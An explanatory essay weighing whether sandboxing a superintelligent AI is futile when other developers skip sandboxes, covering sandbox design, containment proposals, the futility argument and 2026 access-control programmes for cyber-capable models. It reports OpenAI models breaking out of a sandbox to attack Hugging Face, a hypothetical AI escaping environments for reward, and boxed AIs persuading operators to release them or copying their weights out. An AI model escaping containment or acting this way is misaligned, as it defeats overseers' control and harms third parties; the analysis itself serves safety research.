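# Can sandboxing a superintelligent AI work if bad actors will not use sandboxes?

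## What a sandbox is, and who might not use one

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can read, change and communicate with. Some AI researchers have proposed that developers run a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) only inside a sandbox. Critics say this would be futile, because only careful developers would use sandboxes and the danger would come from everyone else.

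### What a sandbox restricts

The idea of a sandbox is older than the proposal to use it on AI. *Sandbox*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, cites a March 2000 bulletin that defines a sandbox as a system that lets an untrusted application run with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network.

Anyone who browses the web with Chrome uses a sandbox. Web pages contain code written by strangers, which the browser has to run to display them. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), a post by the browser's engineers, explains how they contained this code on Windows. Every running program carries an access token, similar to an ID card, which Windows checks when the program tries to open a file or another protected resource. Chrome removes all privileges from the token of the process that draws web pages, so the checks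 fail. Other settings block the process's access to the clipboard, the screen and the keyboard. An attacker who takes over the process through a malicious page should then be unable to read or change the user's files. The engineers acknowledged that the sandbox relies on Windows, so an attacker could still escape through a flaw in Windows' own security or reach a file that someone has mistakenly left open to every user.

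But a page-drawing process would be useless if it couldn't get anything from outside the sandbox. Chromium's *Sandbox*, the current design document, describes a trusted program outside the sandbox, called the broker, which checks each request against a list of permitted actions and carries out those that pass. Most practical sandboxes have a similar opening, and much of their strength depends on what it lets through.

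The AI systems usually considered for sandboxing are agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. Because an agent runs commands, rather than only returning text to a reader as a chatbot does, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits for each component that can execute anything: a partial view of the file system, bounded network access, and no passwords or other credentials unless somebody grants them. Such limits are already routine in commercial products. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, coding agents like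 OpenAI's Codex run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files, network restrictions and a quota of computing resources.

In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a container with no network connection, where it could read the public data files but not alter them. The test software offers six tools: two run code, one summarises data files, one checks the format of a submission without revealing its score, and two search and open a small library of papers, though the published results come from runs without the library tools. Each run had to finish within an hour and 200 messages. The correct answers stayed outside the sandbox, where a grading program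 on the host machine read them after the agent had finished.

All of this was meant to stop the agent from looking up the problems' published solutions online, not to guard against a dangerous machine. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast news events that have already happened, restricts access for the same reason. It lets each agent see only articles dated up to the simulated day, and it blocks every network connection except the one to the company that runs the model. A sandbox meant to contain an agent is built from much the same parts.

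The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses sandboxes for safety. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published by the institute, sorts the restrictions into three groups: which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code, how well the host computer is protected, and what the model can reach over a network. In the institute's design, the model itself runs outside the sandbox. When the model outputs a command, the testing software, called Inspect, sends that command into the sandbox and executes it there.

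A sandbox for a much more capable system has to enclose more. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a container for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability or more. The container would enclose the software on which the AI itself runs. It would close off unintended channels such as radio interference or deleted files left on a disk, keep the AI from altering its own logs, trigger a shutdown if the AI began to probe places it should not, and let the operators restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.

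They also added a restriction on human contact, which browsers do not need. A sufficiently clever system might talk an operator into letting it out, so the developers must decide whom the AI may communicate with and how. They think an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should have no two-way conversations with people, and that at a still higher level even its log files call for great care. Sandboxing is also called containment or boxing. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes "AI boxing" as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison.

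### What a sandbox is not

An air gap is narrower than a sandbox because it restricts only network connections. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines it as the isolation of a computer or network from every external connection, so that data gets in or out only when a person carries it on something like a USB drive. Many sandboxes are less strict and permit a few filtered connections. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap reduces the number of channels but does not stop an AI from corrupting the test data or the machine it runs on. Staff also sometimes create their own connection to get around a technical problem.

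Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes what a model tends to do, while a sandbox limits the effects of what it does. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is in use, describes sandboxing as an isolated environment that the platform provides, in which a tool can operate without affecting the broader system. If the sandbox holds, it works whatever the model's inclinations are, which is useful when nobody is sure of them. Sandboxes have failed in tests, however. OpenAI's agents reached the internet when they were not allowed to, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Refusal training has the advantage that copies of the model keep it, at least until somebody retrains them, while a sandbox stays on the computers where its builders set it up.

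In AI law, a "regulatory sandbox" is a scheme in which a regulator lets a company try out a new product under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The European Union's AI Act provides for such schemes. An AI system can take part in one without being technically isolated.

### Superintelligence and model weights

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No existing system is agreed to be one. Current models are very strong in some areas and weak in others, as the science benchmark described above shows on a small scale. Avanesyan and colleagues found that at least one model's average score beat that of a reproduced expert method on seven of the twelve problems, but every model fell short on the other five, in some cases by a wide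 margin. Nobody has been able to test a superintelligence, so the evidence for and against sandboxing one comes from weaker systems.

The AI model a developer would put in a sandbox is physically a very large file. It is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model under whatever conditions they like. Unlike stealing a conventional weapon, copying the weights leaves the owner's original in place and creates a second one elsewhere.

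Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the *Singapore Consensus* adds that downstream users can use and modify the model without restriction. "Open-weight" is a broader term than "open source". According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an open-source model also comes with its other essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people freely study, change and share it. The difference hardly matters for sandboxing, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

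### Misuse and misalignment

Discussions of powerful AI often conflate misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a person directs an AI system to cause harm, and the system may be working exactly as that person wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms". A misaligned system pursues something its developer never intended, and it can be dangerous even if nobody involved means to do harm.

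AI sandboxes were first meant to guard against misalignment. Babcock and colleagues wanted a place to test systems "with unknown motivations and capabilities", and gave an imaginary case to explain why. A developer trains a highly capable AI to score as high as possible at Super Mario Brothers. The AI finds bugs in the game, as human players have, and uses them to run its own code on the console, which raises its score enormously. It then finds a flaw in the software that simulates the console and runs code on the underlying server, for a higher score still. By now it has been rewarded for breaking out of two restricted environments and may be about to discover the internet. Testing is the main way to learn what such a system would do, but testing it without a container could itself cause an accident.

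This fits the older use of sandboxes in computing, which is to contain programs that aren't trusted. Chromium's engineers design their sandbox assuming that the code inside is malicious. UK AISI is currently concerned about a milder risk, that agents will damage infrastructure by accident, but it is also researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes.

A sandbox by itself does less against misuse. Suppose a perfectly obedient system sits in a perfectly sealed sandbox and answers questions in text. A user who wants instructions for a weapon can still ask for them, and the answer leaves through the channel built for answers. To prevent that, the developer has to control who may question the system and what it may answer. Arguments for and against sandboxing often depend on whether such controls count as part of the sandbox. They do in the sense that matters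 for a superintelligence, since the 2016 proposal included rules about whom the AI may communicate with.

### Four kinds of unconstrained developer

A careful developer runs its most capable systems in a sandbox and accepts the drawbacks, while an unconstrained developer or operator runs a comparable system without one. People could go without a sandbox for quite different reasons, so a measure that works on some of them may have no effect on others.

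A malicious developer wants the AI system to do harm, so an effective sandbox would defeat the purpose. Underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill needed for attacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the report. These tools are far from superintelligent. A malicious developer with a superintelligence would also have some reason to fear it, since a misaligned system might not obey its owner. The developer could well keep it contained during testing, but that would do little to protect the intended victims.

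People with no bad intent may still fail to use a sandbox through carelessness. Babcock and colleagues thought that the first system with human-level general intelligence might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for a narrower range of tasks, and that the experiment might then run without appropriate safeguards. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes a ready-made sandbox, but Anthropic's tool for letting a model operate a computer requires customers to set one up themselves, with a worked example to copy. A careless or hurried customer can skip that step. Even a sandbox that is on by default may be easy to switch off. For example, starting Chromium with the option `--no-sandbox` runs its page-drawing code outside the sandbox.

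A competitor may understand sandboxes well and still decide not to use one, because an AI system with fewer connections and tools is less useful and slower to develop. BISI's commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes companies facing a trade-off between speed to market and thorough safety testing. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues judged that the measures proposed up to then for containing superintelligent systems seemed "too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects". Unlike the malicious developer, this competitor would presumably use a sandbox if the burden were small enough, or if rivals had to use one too.

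Another group that might not use a sandbox is thieves and downloaders, who run a model that somebody else trained, using weights that they stole or that the developer published. Either way, their copy runs outside the original developer's sandbox. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, which summarises the international report, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Better security might stop a thief, but only a decision not to release a model can keep it from downloaders. Thieves and downloaders may be malicious, careless or merely competitive. They form a separate group because they need hardware to run the model, but not the money, data or skill that it took to train it.

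## The argument that sandboxes are futile because others will not use them

People who call sandboxing futile expect the catastrophe to come from a system that was never in a sandbox, so they think the quality of a careful developer's sandbox hardly matters. Versions of this argument go back more than thirty years, and some concern bans or export controls rather than sandboxes.

### Three versions of the argument

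The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and thought they could not avoid doing so. He argued that even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage. Forbidding such advances by law or custom, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge offered no historical evidence for this, and the only such laws he mentioned come from fiction.

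A developer that sandboxes a superintelligence has still built one, so Vinge's point about bans doesn't quite apply to it. He came closer to sandboxes when he discussed Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who had proposed confining superhuman machines and studying their results in safety. One way to confine such a machine is to build rules into its mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unfettered one, and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous kind. A sandbox that makes an AI less useful has the same problem. (Vinge also thought that a superhuman mind would find its way out of physical confinement, which is a separate objection.)

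Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to sandboxes in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that sceptics used to think nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. The pair replied at the time that an AI whose computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless. Developers want AI to cure cancer and invent new technology. They also want revenue, and an AI that can read email and browse the web earns more. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would leave control of the future to an AI "grown by a more reckless actor".

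Yudkowsky and Soares overgeneralize when they write that AI companies make every effort to connect their systems to the internet, since companies also run coding agents in sandboxes with restricted networks. The prediction that reckless rivals will not use sandboxes also gives a company little reason to remove its own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any superintelligence built with current methods to be lethal, so in their view humanity would gain nothing if a cautious company reached superintelligence first with an unsandboxed AI.

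The security expert Bruce Schneier used the word "futile" in an August 2026 essay about a recent attack, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safety filters off and a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Schneier argued that many other models could have done the same. A Czech company, Aisle, had already used a smaller, cheaper model with more sophisticated software around it to reproduce the software flaws found by Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which Schneier considers a rival to the leading American models and which anyone can download and use for an attack.

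He concluded that all attempts at control are futile: limiting models to selected users, controlling exports of models and chips, blocking certain queries, requiring kill switches and pausing research. Most of these measures apply in only one country, and most do not affect models that people run on their own machines. He thought any American lead was down to a few months.

Schneier's list does not include sandboxes, and he discusses cyberattacks by existing models, not superintelligence. The incident he starts from is also a poor example for the futility argument. The models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a developer that was trying to contain them, and a secure sandbox would have prevented the attack regardless of how many open-weight models were available elsewhere.

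### The premises

Applied to superintelligence, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers can build or obtain a dangerous superintelligence.
2. At least one of them will run it without a sandbox.
3. One uncontained superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. One developer's sandbox does not restrain another developer's system.
5. Therefore, sandboxing does not prevent catastrophe.

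The first premise extrapolates from weaker systems. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, contrasts AI with conquered territory, which the conqueror can keep. Other people may copy an AI capability, steal it or discover it themselves. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched leading reasoning models with far more efficient training. This suggests that money and hardware do not protect a lead permanently.

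Yudkowsky (2008) had gone further in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that computers were already everywhere, so only missing knowledge separated the world from dangerous AI. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require large visible installations such as centrifuges. This part of the argument is weaker now, because developers train the leading models in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The best support for the first premise comes from people who can steal or download a trained model, because they don't need to train one themselves. Well-funded competitors also support it. A terrorist group that can neither train a superintelligence nor steal one does not, however malicious it is, because it could not deploy one without a sandbox.

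Several independent reasons support the second premise, that somebody will go without a sandbox. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) gives three reasons why a project might use no containment. Its developers may be unable to contain the system, may believe that containment would not work, or may want the system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. The premise is most secure for malicious developers, because making sandboxes cheaper or easier to use would not change their minds.

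The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will carelessly run a superintelligence without a sandbox. If each developer had, for illustration, an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 36% with two developers and 89% with ten. This can happen even when everyone means well. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* describes situations in which many altruistic people each have the power to do something harmful without knowing that it is harmful. The more of them who act on their own judgement, the more likely it is that one will go ahead. One of the forum's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. A developer who wrongly believes its superintelligence is safe could make the same kind of mistake by running it without a sandbox.

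But developers in a race are not independent, and competition could raise the chance for all of them at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints and otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse. Regulation can sometimes stop such a race within one country, but according to the paper this is much harder between countries. A mathematical model in a report by the research organisation RAND has each side weigh the advantage of being first against dangers that include an uncontrollable AI and war between great powers. The model suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration, although RAND's researchers acknowledge that it leaves out much of the real race's complexity.

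A competitor might still use a sandbox if its rivals did. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they are confident that others will, if they would lose little by being the only careful one, or if they would gain little by exploiting their rivals' caution. The futility argument can therefore be partly self-fulfilling. A company convinced that its rivals will not use sandboxes has less reason to use one itself, and if it drops its own, it makes the second premise true.

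Yudkowsky and Soares state the third premise, that one uncontained system is enough, in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work, similarly expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anybody develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to the institute's *The Problem*. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would affect everyone, including the winner of the race.

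This premise needs more assumptions for some operators than for others. A malicious operator could cause a catastrophe with an obedient system, but a careless or competitive operator's system would probably have to be misaligned or misused. In every case, the premise holds only if nobody can stop the system in time. Schneier makes no such assumption about cyberattacks. He wants defenders to have the best AI available, which would make little sense if a single attacker could always cause a catastrophe.

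The fourth premise is hard to dispute if it is about the sandbox itself. The clearest examples are people who steal or download a system, since they run their copies outside the sandbox. But developers might learn something from a sandboxed system that helps them restrain or withstand other people's systems, and the premise does not cover that possibility.

### How many developers would have to cooperate

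In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing a risk by how much cooperation they need, which is a useful way to think about sandboxing. A strategy needs unanimous cooperation if one defector or a small group can defeat it with catastrophic results. A majority strategy works if most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the countries in the United Nations, act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task.

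Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noted that people keep proposing them. He thought that majority strategies could sometimes work, given decades of effort and some luck, but that local strategies were usually the most plausible. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

If one uncontained superintelligence can destroy humanity and nobody can stop it, sandboxing is a unanimous strategy, meaning that it works only if every developer uses it. Yudkowsky considered a similar proposal, to build AIs that choose not to increase their capabilities beyond a fixed point. He argued that these capped AIs "cancel out of the equation" unless they can defeat uncapped ones or prevent people from building them, because humanity would otherwise keep developing AIs until one was fatal. A sandboxed superintelligence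 need not have its intelligence capped, but if it cannot affect anything outside its sandbox, it cannot stop an uncontained one either.

If a single uncontained system could do serious damage but not cause a global catastrophe, sandboxing would be a majority strategy. Yudkowsky compared this situation to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and those who did not could do only limited harm. Legislation would be worthwhile even if some developers broke it, because the rest of society could cope with the failures. No treaty can change how much damage one superintelligence is able to do, and Yudkowsky added that which of these worlds we are in is no more up to us than the speed of light is.

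Sandboxing could even be a local strategy if the contained system gave its developer a way to protect everyone else. Yudkowsky thought the most likely case was a "first-mover effect", in which the first AI to pass some threshold determines what happens afterwards. If that AI was friendly, by which he meant that it did not want to harm humanity, it could prevent a hostile one from appearing. He therefore wanted the first AI to be friendly and did not rely on anyone containing it. A boxed AI could protect the world only through the results its developer let out, such as designs for better defences. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a developer who carries out an AI's plans without being able to understand them has in effect let the AI act in the world.

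Yudkowsky thought the hopeless case was unlikely. It requires both that one AI can destroy humanity despite all the friendly AIs and that no AI can stop researchers from building more. But his optimism does not carry over easily to sandboxes, because he was imagining friendly AIs that are free to intervene, and a sandbox takes that freedom away. A stricter sandbox therefore brings its developer closer to needing everyone else to use one too.

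### Insufficient or futile

If the four premises are true, a careful developer cannot prevent catastrophe just by sandboxing its own system. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems*, a textbook chapter, similarly argues that making individual AI systems reliable is not enough to avoid all the risks from AI, because some come from the way developers and nations compete. But insufficient measures are often worth taking, so calling sandboxing futile requires the further claim that it changes nothing.

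Scientists study the most dangerous viruses in high-containment laboratories, often wearing suits with their own air supply. The rooms are sealed and kept at a lower air pressure than outside, so that air leaks in rather than out, and filters clean the air before it leaves the building. A terrorist growing a virus in a garage would use none of this, but that is no reason for the laboratories to remove their filters, which are there to prevent accidents. The last person known to have died of smallpox, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in 1978, probably caught it from a laboratory in the same building.

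The laboratories' precautions reduce the total risk because an accident and an attack are separate ways for an outbreak to start. *A Model of Pathways* similarly describes superintelligence containment as failing either if a developer uses none or if the AI escapes from it. Preventing one kind of failure lowers the overall chance of catastrophe unless the other was certain to cause it anyway. A developer that removed its sandbox because others have none would itself be running the uncontained AI that the argument is about, perhaps before anyone else could.

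A defender of the futility argument can reply that biology is a poor comparison, because a terrorist with a virus might fail, and even a successful attack would probably leave most people alive. If somebody is certain to release a superintelligence that is certain to kill everyone, preventing an earlier accident only delays extinction. This is the best case for calling sandboxes futile, and the reasoning is valid, but it requires near-certainty about both the release and the deaths. It also assumes that nothing a careful developer or a government did with the extra time could change the outcome.

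None of the three versions of the argument includes all of this. Vinge came close to treating superintelligence as inevitable, but he thought people could still set its initial conditions and make the result less hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that an uncontained superintelligence would be fatal, but they say AI will spread "absent a radical change of course", which allows for such a change. Schneier's essay is about attacks that defenders can resist.

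Some critics think restraint is worse than futile because it weakens the people who practise it. Schneier writes that when Hugging Face came under attack, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the attack, because both companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. It used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Yudkowsky's chapter mentions an older form of the complaint, that if governments outlaw very powerful computers, only outlaws will have them. He said that those who want restrictions must show that the benefits of fewer people having the technology outweigh the risks of the wrong people having it.

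This objection is stronger against bans and access limits than against sandboxes, because a developer can test a model in a sandbox and then give defenders access to it, possibly inside sandboxes of their own. Sandboxing becomes a serious disadvantage when it is so strict that the model is hardly any use to the people who need it, or when it slows work so much that a reckless rival gets ahead. The size of that disadvantage depends on the sandbox's design. Babcock and colleagues considered the strongest containment proposals too burdensome for competitive projects, but argued that less burdensome containment could still reduce the risks.

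## The reply that a sandbox lowers risk when access is limited

Most bad actors, such as ordinary criminal gangs and terrorist groups, could not afford to train a superintelligence, so they would have to get one from someone who had built it. They could pay to use it, steal its weights, work with an insider, train an imitation on its answers or reconstruct it from published research. The reply to the futility argument is that a careful developer can obstruct all of these routes, which reduces the number of people who could run a superintelligence without a sandbox.

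Because a sandbox alone does little against misuse, the developer also has to decide who may use the model, what it will do for them and who can reach the weights. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. People worried about dangerous AI research had mostly been debating whether to publish code and models. Shevlane pointed out that a developer can instead keep a model on its own computers and let people use it through a cloud service. The developer can permit safe uses and block dangerous ones, and users can't remove the restrictions because they never hold the software. A developer that discovers misuse can also close the account, but it can't recall weights that somebody has already copied.

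### The limits on each route

The easiest way to get at a powerful model is to open an account. Developers respond by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring what customers do. OpenAI uses both methods for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it introduced in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), separate programs called classifiers also check for dangerous requests, and the company applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though the classifiers might catch some of those. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security.

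A stricter limit is to prevent customers from talking to the model at all. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the company's most capable model in the background and give the customer only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot ask for an attack instead. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, which seems right. However, a customer with an unusual problem cannot explore it with the model. The developer must also ensure that customers scan only their own code, since a list of flaws in somebody else's would be useful to an attacker.

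None of these controls matter to someone who has the weights. To protect them, a developer can encrypt the files, keep them on a few closely guarded machines and limit how fast data can leave the building. The speed limit works because weights are so large. For example, if a model's weights take up one terabyte and the network lets out one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, even if the thief had the whole connection and nobody noticed. The model's text answers are tiny by comparison, so such a limit need not interfere with ordinary use.

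A sandbox helps here too, because it restricts the AI's ability to send files out. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility that an escaped model could copy itself and the company's research code to a server the company doesn't control. But strong security slows a research company whose staff need to move quickly. When OpenAI tightened its research environments after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those measures were aimed mainly at misbehaving models, but many of the same network controls would also hinder a thief. A state intelligence service, which would need to succeed only once, might still get through them.

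Employees and contractors may already have access. Transformer notes that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the guardrails of the public one. A malicious employee could use such a version to carry out a cyberattack, or could get a well-behaved AI to hand its weights to a foreign government. A company can let fewer people use these versions, log how they are used and require a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights. These controls also slow safety research, since testers need the unrestricted model to find out how dangerous it is. The company must still trust the people who keep their access. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but according to Transformer it sets no minimum standard for managing them.

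A rival can also get some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of the first model's answers. To make this harder, developers can cap the number of questions per customer, hide the model's intermediate reasoning or admit only customers whose identity they have checked. These limits inconvenience heavy users, and hiding the reasoning makes answers harder to check. A determined imitator can spread its questions over many accounts, but it still needs a reasonably good model of its own and the hardware to train it. Distillation is therefore a more realistic option for a competing company than for a terrorist group.

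Published methods are the hardest to limit, because a developer cannot choose who reads a paper. For some of its security findings, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full details. The hash reveals nothing useful by itself, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can confirm that it had them when it published the hash. The company also gives the tools it built for finding vulnerabilities only to trusted security teams that ask for them. OpenAI published the architecture of its automated system for finding and fixing flaws so that other defenders could adapt it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Attackers can read it too. Secrecy would deprive honest researchers of the same knowledge, and it would not stop employees from taking what they know to another company or outsiders from discovering it independently,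 though anyone who learned the methods would still need the computers to train a model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Companies began to apply limits like these to their strongest models in 2026, because of what the models could do in cybersecurity. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

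Anthropic gave model access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share as much of what they learned as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

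Unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the first day. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes them as a handful of members of a private online forum who had used the model regularly since then, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026), which also relayed Bloomberg's reporting, said that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly still had access more than two weeks after the launch. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

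This was a serious failure of limited access. A group with worse intentions could have spent those weeks looking for ways into hospital or bank networks. But the reports describe people using the model on systems where Anthropic could cut them off. No report mentions the group obtaining the weights, a theft that Anthropic could not have reversed.

In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it gave existing participants a successor, Mythos 5, and released a version called Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 blocked some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to a weaker model. Red Hot Cyber reports that Anthropic suddenly suspended access to both on 12 June. The US government had ordered the suspension under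 its export controls. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three. The terms, as they stood in early December, come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
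| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

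Applicants prove their identity and describe their security work. For the two higher levels they must also attest to background checks and to using only devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses at every level, and by default it keeps records of what participants do with the models.

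By late November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted users, at less than a third of the original price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is for general use, are the same underlying model. Anthropic therefore relies on its safeguards to keep the public from using the restricted abilities, and anyone who gets round them has in effect got round the vetting too.

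### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began verifying cybersecurity users in February 2026 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability defined in its safety rules, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

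OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions and released the rest more widely. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI controls entry to Daybreak through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and signed legal statements, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. A more selective level, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specifically for security work.

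Two days after its announcement about Astra, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for defenders such as water utilities, local governments and small banks. It said thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces already used Daybreak. In November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. A limited number of Daybreak Red customers got it first, with extra identity checks and more monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

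### The defenders who are shut out

The main objection to limited access is that it keeps out people who need the model for protection. Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with a Chinese model because the leading American ones blocked the work. Schneier guesses that the company's French origins probably kept it from getting special access. OpenAI had switched off the attacking models' safety filters, so they worked without the restrictions that hindered Hugging Face.

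Schneier also has a longer-term reason for giving defenders the best models. AI now writes a great deal of software, and attackers will use newer models to find flaws in code that older models wrote. He thinks it is impossible to give people the ability to defend without also giving them the ability to attack.

The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that the limits were badly designed for emergencies, but weaker evidence against limiting access in general, because no outsider had obtained the attacking models. The objection is most convincing where attackers already have a substitute for the restricted model. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the restrictions in Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If such a model is nearly as good as the restricted one, the restriction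 hinders defenders and barely affects attackers. If only one developer had a superintelligence, outsiders would have nothing comparable to attack with, and denying them all access would do less harm.

### Vetting defenders

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes are meant to vet defenders and give them access, but admission does not necessarily let a defender do much more. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2% for defenders in Daybreak Blue, the lower level of approval. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red customers could use, completed 95%. Many defenders never need to do this kind of work, but those who do gained almost nothing from Daybreak Blue.

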